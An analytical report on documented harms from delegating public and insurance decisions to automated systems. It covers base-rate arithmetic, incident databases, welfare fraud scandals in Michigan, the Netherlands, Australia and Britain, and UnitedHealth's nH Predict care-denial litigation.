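# Harms from giving AI systems control over decisions and weapons: the evidence so far

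## What it means to give an AI system control

Delegation means handing a decision, or the practical power over it, to a machine. Governments, companies and armed forces do this when they use software to make decisions about people, or to prepare those decisions so fully that an official has little left to do. Such software checks benefit claims for fraud, predicts how long a patient will need care, scores job applicants, suggests rents and proposes targets for air strikes.

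Some of these systems use machine learning, which derives statistical patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Others follow a fixed, written rule, such as a comparison of two income figures, and some of the worst harms came from these simple systems. Public debate tends to call both kinds "AI", which does little damage as long as one says which kind was used. The distinction matters because anyone can read a bad rule and argue with it, while a learned pattern may be opaque even to the people who built the system.

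### Three grades of control

The grades of control differ in when, if ever, a human can stop the machine's output from taking effect.

At the lowest level of control, the system recommends an action and a human approves it. This is called a decision-support system. Police facial recognition software, for example, compares a photograph from an investigation with a gallery of known faces and returns the likeliest matches, and an officer then decides whether a match justifies an arrest. Although an officer makes the decision, the wrong person can still be arrested. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two such entries among the summer's additions to a public database of AI harms, in which police in Maryland and Florida reportedly arrested the wrong person after relying on facial recognition.

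At the next level of control, the system decides and a human may overturn the decision afterwards. For example, automated moderation software on a chat platform bans an account at once, and a person looks at the ban only if the user complains, so the work of correcting an error falls on the person it harmed. Software whose output settles, or nearly settles, a decision about a person is called an automated decision system. In July 2026, Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images, an incident that is also on Atherton's list.

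At the highest level of control, the system acts without human approval. A robotaxi chooses its own turns, and no appeal can undo a collision. Once launched, an autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets without further human action.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses similar labels in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Entries are tagged "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" or "human-out-of-the-loop", for low, medium and high autonomy. The tags are useful but can mislead, because one product may span several grades. For example, the monitor uses "human-on-the-loop" for a network of licence-plate cameras in an Oklahoma court case. The cameras log every passing car without human approval, but a deputy chose to search the log for a particular driver. It is safer to assess the autonomy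 of each step separately.

### How approval becomes a formality

A system can move from recommending to deciding without any change to its code. Suppose a caseworker receives 200 fraud flags a day. That leaves a little over two minutes for each, enough to read the name and score but hardly enough to call an employer. The caseworker also has a reason to accept the flags, because they will be questioned if they clear someone who is later found to have committed fraud, but can blame the software if they accept a false flag. The official procedure still requires a human to approve every case, but in practice the software decides, and the claimant has to find someone willing to overturn the result.

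Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe a rubber-stamp process in which the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. They ask whether the human has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. They count it as delegation when someone adopts a chatbot's answer in a decision that matters, with little checking, but not when someone asks it for background.

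Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can weaken human review even when reviewers have time to check. But people don't always show this bias, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also point to decades of research in which people under-used machines or rejected them after seeing them err. Experimenters have measured the strength of automation bias under controlled conditions. So one cannot assume that people in a particular office show it just because they use software.

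The rate at which reviewers overrule an AI system doesn't show whether they are checking its recommendations carefully, though both critics and defenders cite it. Reviewers may approve 99% of recommendations because they aren't paying attention or because the recommendations are very good. To find out which, someone has to investigate a sample of the approved cases and see whether the recommendations were right.

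### What a small error rate does to a large population

In an invented but realistic example, a welfare agency pays 1,000,000 claimants, 1% of whom cheat. It buys a tool that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claimants | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

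Of the 58,500 people the system flagged, 49,500 (about 85%) did nothing wrong. Each of them is a false positive, a person or object that the system wrongly flagged.

Most people find the result surprising, since a tool that catches nine cheats in ten and errs on one honest person in twenty sounds respectable. The trouble is that honest claimants outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the honest group is far bigger than nearly the whole of the dishonest one. If *p* is the share of cheats, *s* the share of cheats caught and *f* the share of honest people wrongly flagged, the innocent share of all flags is

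*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which describes the population and is unrelated to how well the tool works. If a vendor tested the tool on a sample of half cheats and half honest people, only about one in every nineteen people flagged would be innocent. That figure would be useless to the agency even if the test were honest. With 1% cheats, the agency would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the people flagged to be guilty.

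How the flags affect people depends on the grade of control. If a flag only prompts an official to look at the file, most of the 49,500 innocent people flagged may never notice. If it stops a payment or triggers a demand for money, it harms all of them. Even if reviewers cleared four in five of the innocent people and never cleared a cheat, 9,900 innocent people would remain flagged alongside 9,000 cheats. At an hour per file, review would also keep about 34 officials busy for a year, which is a problem for an agency that bought the tool to save on staff.

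None of this arithmetic is special to machines. Human investigators with the same error rates would produce the same 85%. But if they could get through only 20,000 randomly chosen files a year, they would wrongly accuse 990 people instead of 49,500. (They would also catch 180 cheats instead of 9,000, and the tool's defenders are entitled to say so.)

### Three questions for any case

A documented harm has happened to identifiable people, and there is evidence of it on record, such as a court's finding, an audit or a refund. An allegation in a lawsuit is not a documented harm until someone has tested it. A speculative risk is a harm that has not happened but that people argue could happen, based on theory, trends or simulations. It may deserve attention, but it needs a different kind of argument.

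Attributing a harm to an AI system means showing that the system's output helped cause it. The output need not be the only cause, but with a different output, or none, the outcome would probably have changed. Attribution is fairly easy when a system acts alone and hardest for decision-support systems, because a person approved the decision and may have had other reasons for it. For example, a detective who arrests the wrong man after a facial recognition match may also have had a witness who picked him out. Without a log of what the software returned, who saw it and what else they relied on, it may never be possible to tell whether the output made a difference.

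Assessing the harm from an AI system requires a human baseline, meaning how well people would have decided without it. Officials accused honest claimants of fraud long before they had software, and human drivers kill people every day. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, likewise say that a full analysis must subtract the harm that an AI system avoids by displacing other causes of harm. If an agency never measured the errors of its old procedure, neither its critics nor its defenders can show whether the system did better than people would have. A favourable comparison would not undo the harm to individuals, since a claimant whom the software wrongly accused has still lost the money, even if caseworkers would have wrongly accused more people.

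### Counting incidents

People who try to look up how often AI systems cause harm, instead of examining cases one by one, most often turn to two public databases.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the larger of the two databases, held about 19,533 entries on 1 December 2026. An "incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and a "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service groups articles into events and passes on those with AI-related tags, and language models then sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The monitor is likely to count reports that appear more than four days after an event as a separate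 event.

The AI Incident Database is smaller and run by human editors. Volunteers submit mostly news articles, and the editors group them into incidents, defined as alleged harms or near-harms in which an AI system is implicated. By November 2026 the incident IDs had reached at least 1811, though they are only a rough guide to the total number of incidents. Incident 1811 is a mistaken arrest in San Diego after police reportedly relied on a licence-plate reader.

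Much of what the two databases hold has little to do with delegated decisions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards among the 14,530 entries in the OECD's monitor in the spring of 2026. A hazard can be as slight as a public warning, such as a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in global asset values, recorded in one of the OECD entries for 1 December. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD's entries for actual harm, merged them with two other databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Malicious use accounted for 43% of these. Of the 148 new incidents in Atherton's batch, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and 8 fell under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions.

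The deeper difficulty is that a rate needs a denominator, and news reports do not contain one. Mengesha and colleagues separate a raw count into its parts, roughly as follows:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded.

A count of AI incidents may double because AI causes harm more often, because more people use it, or because the press reports on it more. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but AI use and press interest also grew greatly in those years. The OECD notes on the front page of its incident monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

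Mengesha and colleagues show that a count of incidents can be a poor guide to the rate of harm. They studied conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of conversations that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the total number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to about a third. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all other chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers put the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen at 59%. Any reasonable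 correction would still leave a very large gap between the 12 database entries and the roughly 4 million conversations that went badly.

The recording of harms is also very uneven. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was behind it and tell a reporter. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies that provide or deploy the systems reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that this kind of record favours acute, legally visible and alarming events over harms that build up slowly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the number of reports also rises with public excitement about AI, then falls as failures become routine and get less press coverage.

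Many delegated decisions cause harm that draws little attention. As an example, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. The OECD's filter will also miss harm from a fixed rule in a benefits office if the articles about it never mention AI.

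The databases are still useful for finding cases and for showing that a certain kind of failure has happened at least once. But each entry needs checking against the underlying evidence. For example, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, on the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, states as fact that algorithmic recommendations "contributed to" the attack, although the evidence available in March 2026 was not strong enough to support that certainty.

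## False fraud accusations in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia

Incident databases tend to miss harm in benefits offices, but courts, auditors and public inquiries have documented it for more than a decade. The three best-known cases began between 2013 and 2015, when Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia used software to identify people who had supposedly claimed too much, then demanded the money back. Hundreds of thousands of these people owed nothing, or the government could not prove that they owed anything. Only the Dutch system used machine learning.

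### Michigan: silence as an admission of fraud

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its thirty-year-old computer system with the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly everyone who investigated fraud. By all appearances MiDAS followed simple, fixed rules. The law professor Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, traces how it arrived at an accusation:

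1. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with other records from the previous six years and looked for discrepancies.
2. When it found one, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The agency sent no email or letter about it. Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in.
3. If the claimant didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. No official looked at the case.
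4. Benefits stopped at once, and the agency demanded up to four times the original sum, plus interest. Its letters gave no facts and often went to the wrong address. Most people learned of the finding only after the thirty days for an appeal had passed.

Many of the discrepancies came from the system itself. The agency had lost data in the move from its old computers, and MiDAS ignored some of the documents that claimants had sent in on paper. It also spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who truthfully reported having no work in a given week appeared to be hiding wages.

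Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people in this way. A 2016 review of over 22,000 of the findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. That is the figure people usually quote, but a fuller review the next year is more informative. As Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, it covered 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, of which 85% were wrong, and 22,589 in which an official had played some part, of which 44% were wrong. (Both rates concern fraud. Some of the people cleared may still have received too much through an honest mistake.)

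The state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. It collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Some penalties exceeded $187,000. People lost homes, and some could not find work because the fraud finding appeared in background checks. Gilman puts the number of bankruptcies at more than 1,000 in one passage and more than 11,000 in another, and neither figure allows for unemployed people who would have gone bankrupt anyway. The debts themselves can be attributed to the automated system about as confidently as any harm can be, since no human took part in the decision.

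Michigan stopped the automated findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. In 2017 it refunded $20.8 million, dropped criminal charges against 186 people and passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings. A class action that lasted about a decade ended in 2024 with a further $20 million, and two contractors paid a total of $180,000. A later suit, over money the agency had collected from people before deciding their appeals, led to a $55 million settlement that still awaited final approval in April 2025.

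### The Netherlands: a risk score and an unforgiving rule

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of daycare, up to 90% for poor households. From 2013 the tax authority gave each application a risk score, using a model trained on past cases to recognise suspect claims. Low income and a second nationality raised the score. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for them.

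The next steps depended on people and the law. The authority asked parents for proof of entitlement without telling them which document was missing. If the proof didn't satisfy the authority, it could reclaim the whole year's benefit, even when only a small part was in dispute. A family whose benefit had covered 90% of its daycare costs could be left with a debt it had no hope of repaying.

As many as 30,000 parents faced such demands. Gilman cites an estimate that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to come under suspicion. In 94% of cases, the government could not show wrongful intent. Families fell into poverty, some parents killed themselves, and the authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into care. Not every removal can be attributed to the accusations, because poor families already have more contact with child protection services.

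A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Its prime minister won the election two months later. The state promised victims up to €30,000 each, but Gilman writes that payments have been so slow that the victims' private debts have kept growing.

The Dutch government also ran a system called SyRI, which linked records from several agencies to find likely fraudsters and concentrated on poor districts with many migrants. A court in The Hague ruled it unlawful in 2020 on grounds of privacy and secrecy. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check it. The court did not establish that SyRI had cost anyone money.

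### Australia: the average that invented debts

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and used only simple arithmetic. The tax office had records of people's annual earnings, while the benefits agency, Centrelink, based each fortnight's payment on earnings in that fortnight. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26, compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported, and treated any gap as undeclared income unless the person could prove otherwise.

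Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the other 13. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To see how averaging creates a debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | In work | On benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
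| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year, and few people with such steady earnings need unemployment benefit for part of the year. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, points out that the departments already held data showing that their clients' incomes were unstable.

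According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. It was legally flawed because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the government had not proved any debt based on one. Some recipients may have owed money, but the scheme had no way to identify them. Most notices alleged a debt and not a crime, though the royal commission that investigated the scheme in 2023 found that it had "made many people feel like criminals".

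People borrowed, ran up credit card debt or emptied their retirement savings to pay. Gilman reports at least three known suicides. The evidence linking the scheme to these deaths is individual testimony, such as that of bereaved mothers to the royal commission. No statistical comparison shows whether the scheme contributed to other deaths.

The Federal Court declared a Robodebt debt unlawful in November 2019, and the government abandoned the scheme. *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025) recounts how tribunal rulings, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had all failed to stop it earlier. The first class action settlement committed the government to repaying more than A$751 million and withdrawing over A$1 billion in debts. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, which adds A$475 million in compensation. That would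 be about A$900 each if shared equally among everyone who received a false debt.

### Policy or automation?

The sociologist Paul Henman argued in 2025 that Robodebt was not a technological failure, and blamed a public service too eager to please its ministers. Carney concedes that even calling Robodebt automated decision-making is a stretch, since it mostly removed the people from an existing process for matching records. But removing the people is what this report means by delegation, so the best way to test the objection is to examine what each part of the schemes contributed.

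Bad rules caused much of the harm. Clerks who divided annual incomes by 26 by hand would have produced the same false debts. Michigan provides some evidence for this, since 44% of the fraud findings that involved an official were still wrong. Those officials used the same faulty data as MiDAS, and human review does little to prevent errors when reviewers have bad records and bad instructions.

Shifting the burden of proof onto the accused probably did more damage than the rules themselves. Normally an agency that claims a debt has to prove it. Michigan treated a failure to respond as proof, Dutch parents had to refute a charge that nobody had explained, and Australians had to find payslips from years before or accept the average. The Australian website led some people to admit a debt by clicking "next". If Centrelink had been required to ask employers what they had paid and when, it would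 have discovered the averaging error on the first phone call. Errors also created little work for the agencies, because claimants had to check the false matches.

Staff cuts then removed the people who could have corrected the errors. Michigan's agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. In Australia, it was nearly impossible to reach anyone with the power to make a decision.

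Political pressure kept the schemes going after their faults were known. Australian ministers had promised billions in savings and talked about widespread fraud, though the royal commission put fraud at under 0.1% of cases. When the failures became public in 2017, the ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. The Dutch inquiry found that officials had assumed that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. In Michigan, one administrative judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Agency managers responded to such criticism by complaining to the judges' superiors.

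People made all of these decisions, which is a fair defence of automation, but the decisions don't explain the number of false accusations. If an officer had spent two hours on each of Robodebt's 794,000 debts, the work would have occupied more than 900 people for a year. Much of the promised saving depended on not employing them. Those officers would also have talked to claimants, and some would have noticed that the debts made no sense.

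Automation also made the error hard to correct. When a tribunal cancelled one person's debt, the same rule went on producing other debts. Officials who lose a case may handle the next one differently, but someone has to order a change to a program, and the people who could do so were counting on the savings.

The Michigan figures give this reading some support. Findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong about twice as often as those that involved an official. This comparison was not an experiment, so officials may have received different kinds of cases, but the gap is large. The individual accusations were false because of the policy, and automation made it possible to issue hundreds of thousands of them.

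The harm in the Dutch case is harder to attribute to the model. The model influenced which parents came under review, so it contributed to the discrimination, but it did not determine how harshly the state treated them. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used. It is hard to say how many of the 30,000 would have been spared without the model.

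### Britain repeats some of the mistakes

In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, tried to find parents who had left the country but still claimed child benefit. It compared benefit claims with Home Office travel records, a simple check with no reported use of machine learning. The records included flights people had booked but never taken. One family did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, The Detail reports in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

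At first HMRC stopped the payments and told the parents afterwards. It had also dropped a check against payroll records, which would have shown that many of the supposed emigrants were still working in Britain. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) attributes this to a lack of experienced staff.

Press counts of the families affected vary. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) has the best figures. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* reports that by January 2026 HMRC had restored payments in over 70% of the initial cases and changed its approach.

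A 38% hit rate on that many enquiries would mean that about 9,000 people were claiming money they weren't entitled to, and HMRC expects the scheme to save £366 million over five years. *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that the auditors approved of the search for new methods. But none of this required HMRC to stop payments before questioning claimants. HMRC now plans to resume the scheme.

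### The DWP's fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has been more careful. It runs Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and since 2021 it has used machine learning to screen requests for advances, which are repayable loans for people awaiting their first payment. The model scores each request, and those with high scores go to an employee, mixed with a random control sample. The employee doesn't see the score or know that the model chose the case, which removes the most obvious source of automation bias. When the employee approves a flagged request, the money typically arrives one day late.

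*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, finds that fraud was 2.9 times as common among flagged requests as in a random sample. Most flagged requests could still be genuine, because honest applicants far outnumber fraudsters. The assessment also counts a request as fraudulent whenever an employee refused it, so if an employee wrongly refused a flagged request, that counts as a success for the model.

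The assessment also found that the model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, although flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged. Flags were correct about equally often in both groups, so non-UK nationals were also roughly twice as likely to be flagged wrongly. DWP said it would retrain the model, but that it had "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

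DWP could not test for bias by race or any other legally protected characteristic except age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had also found disparities by disability and marital status.

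The model's benefits look small. In a letter to MPs, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) put its direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, and said its other controls had prevented far more fraud. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department did not answer when journalists asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

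### No undue harm?

DWP has often cited a finding by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In its 2022–23 annual report, the department wrote that the ICO had found no evidence of "any undue harm or financial detriment" from algorithms in the welfare system. *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, by the ICO's deputy commissioner Bonner (2023), is slightly stronger. It states that the ICO had found no evidence of any harm and understood that a person was meaningfully involved before any final decision on entitlement.

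The finding is narrower than it seems, because the inquiry centred on 11 local councils and their suppliers, many of whom said they used a simple algorithm and no AI. The ICO (2023) said in response to a freedom of information request that it had also considered relevant DWP systems, but it withheld some of its findings. The inquiry also ended more than two years before DWP published the disparities in its advances model.

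The critics' figures mostly concern a different tool, which selects housing benefit claims for review. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the tool wrongly flagged 200,000 people over three years and that the needless checks cost £4.4 million. In the pilot, two in three high-risk cases had involved a wrong payment. The campaign group calls the reviews intrusive, and they surely worried many people, but being selected for review did not in itself mean having to pay money.

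Both sides can therefore be right, because a regulator may look for financial loss while a campaigner counts needless reviews. The tools have sent large numbers of honest people through checks, but so far nobody has shown that they created false debts like those in Australia.

Outsiders have trouble finding out more than this. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the advances model and took no further action. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had given it assurances, some of them classified, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That may well be true, but a model can pick up nationality through other details of a claim, and the 2.27 ratio exists whatever the inputs are. In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a tribunal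 dismissed an appeal by a man who had asked in 2022 for the department's privacy assessments of its profiling tools.

The use of such tools is spreading. In October 2026 a minister told MPs that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial in which a model picks claims for review and staff make every decision. The two statements are compatible because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, but the two may feel similar to a claimant who has to produce bank statements.

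### Amsterdam's fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than any of these governments to avoid harm. Its model, Smart Check, would have selected welfare applications for caseworkers to investigate. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* followed the project and published its history in June 2025. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant, but not nationality, gender or postcode. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. It also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the project altogether.

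The first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data until the difference largely disappeared. But when the city tested the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check in November 2023 and left caseworkers to decide which applications to investigate.

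## Denied care: insurers' prediction tools

American health insurers use prediction software when deciding how much longer to pay for a patient's stay in a nursing facility. The best-known tool is nH Predict, which the insurer UnitedHealth uses for older patients recovering from a hospital stay. Patients and their families say the tool made decisions that doctors should have made. UnitedHealth denies this.

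The patients belong to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, and the insurer must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers. The insurer keeps what it doesn't spend, so it has a financial incentive to spend less on expensive care. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

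An insurer can refuse to pay before the patient is admitted, in a check called prior authorization, or stop paying during the stay. The main lawsuit over nH Predict concerns patients whose coverage ended during a stay, but the best statistics cover only prior authorization.

### From a forecast to a last day of payment

NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, began managing some care for UnitedHealth's patients in July 2019 and became part of the UnitedHealth group in May 2020. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how many days in the facility and how much therapy the patient will need, how far they will recover and where they are likely to go next. Little is public about the data behind these estimates. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design and purpose, but not its data, rules or source code.

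UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use the estimate:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, consults nH Predict when choosing a date to review the patient's stay.
2. For the review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either extends the coverage or refers the case to a doctor. Coordinators cannot refuse coverage themselves.
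3. The doctor, called a medical director, checks the records against Medicare's criteria. If the doctor decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the patient receives a notice that coverage is ending.

On this account, nH Predict is a fairly weak decision-support system, since it influences the date of the review but not the result. The date still matters because a patient with a short forecast comes up for review sooner, and each review is another chance for coverage to end.

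The critics' account differs mainly on what happened to staff who disagreed with the forecast. The subcommittee cites reporting by the medical news site STAT that UnitedHealth set performance goals requiring employees to follow the algorithm's recommendations closely. A coordinator with such a goal would have a strong reason to refer any patient about to stay longer than forecast. UnitedHealth resisted disclosing how it evaluated coordinators, arguing that coordinators can't deny care, but the court ordered it to produce those records.

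In one case in the Senate report, nH Predict estimated that a patient admitted to a nursing facility on 3 June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. The timing doesn't show whether a doctor simply adopted the estimate or properly reviewed the case on the predicted end date. UnitedHealth probably didn't insure this patient, because naviHealth only started working for it in July 2019.

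### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023, and they want to represent everyone denied benefits by UnitedHealth since November 2019 because of its prediction tool, nH Predict. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Lokken was having physical therapy in early July, that it later denied coverage, that appeals followed and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies that nH Predict made the decision.

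In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. A victory for the plaintiffs would be strong evidence that UnitedHealth delegated decisions to software, but not that the decisions were medically wrong, because the court will not decide whether Lokken needed more therapy.

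*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs access to much of what they need to make their case. This includes documents on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement and how much it expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth. The order did not settle whether nH Predict decides coverage.

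The case is moving slowly. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court postponed a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining dates (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

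It also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar customers from claiming that they overpaid when a regulator has approved the price. This matters because one of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is the extra premium that members paid for doctors' reviews they allege they never got, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Five of the eight original patients are now represented by their estates.

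### Denial rates before and after automation

The subcommittee's majority staff obtained figures that insurers do not normally publish. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019. The rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care rose only slightly, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

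| Share of requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

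Multiplying these rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 refusals by UnitedHealthcare in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. The subcommittee found no sign that members needed less of this care, so UnitedHealthcare probably became stricter, though it is much harder to show that nH Predict was the reason.

The figures cover requests for admission, while the dispute over nH Predict is mostly about the length of stays. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on the tool to refuse admission and that coordinators have not used it in prior authorization since May 2023. The second claim suggests that coordinators did use it before then, while refusals were rising. A company presentation from January 2022 also described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

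About 40% of the additional refusals were for rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either, and the court found no evidence that it does. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its refusal rate for nursing facilities was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. The timing is also unclear. naviHealth started work for UnitedHealthcare in 2019, but the subcommittee treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing nursing-facility admissions. The refusal rate for those admissions had already risen fivefold by 2021.

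The evidence is better for a different tool, a model UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021 that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. According to an internal committee's minutes, reviews became faster and the refusal rate rose. The company attributed the increase to reviewers finding evidence for refusal that the original review had missed. Clinicians still made every refusal, so a tool may lead people to refuse more requests even if it cannot refuse any itself. The minutes do not give the size of the increase, and no outsider has checked whether the extra refusals were correct.

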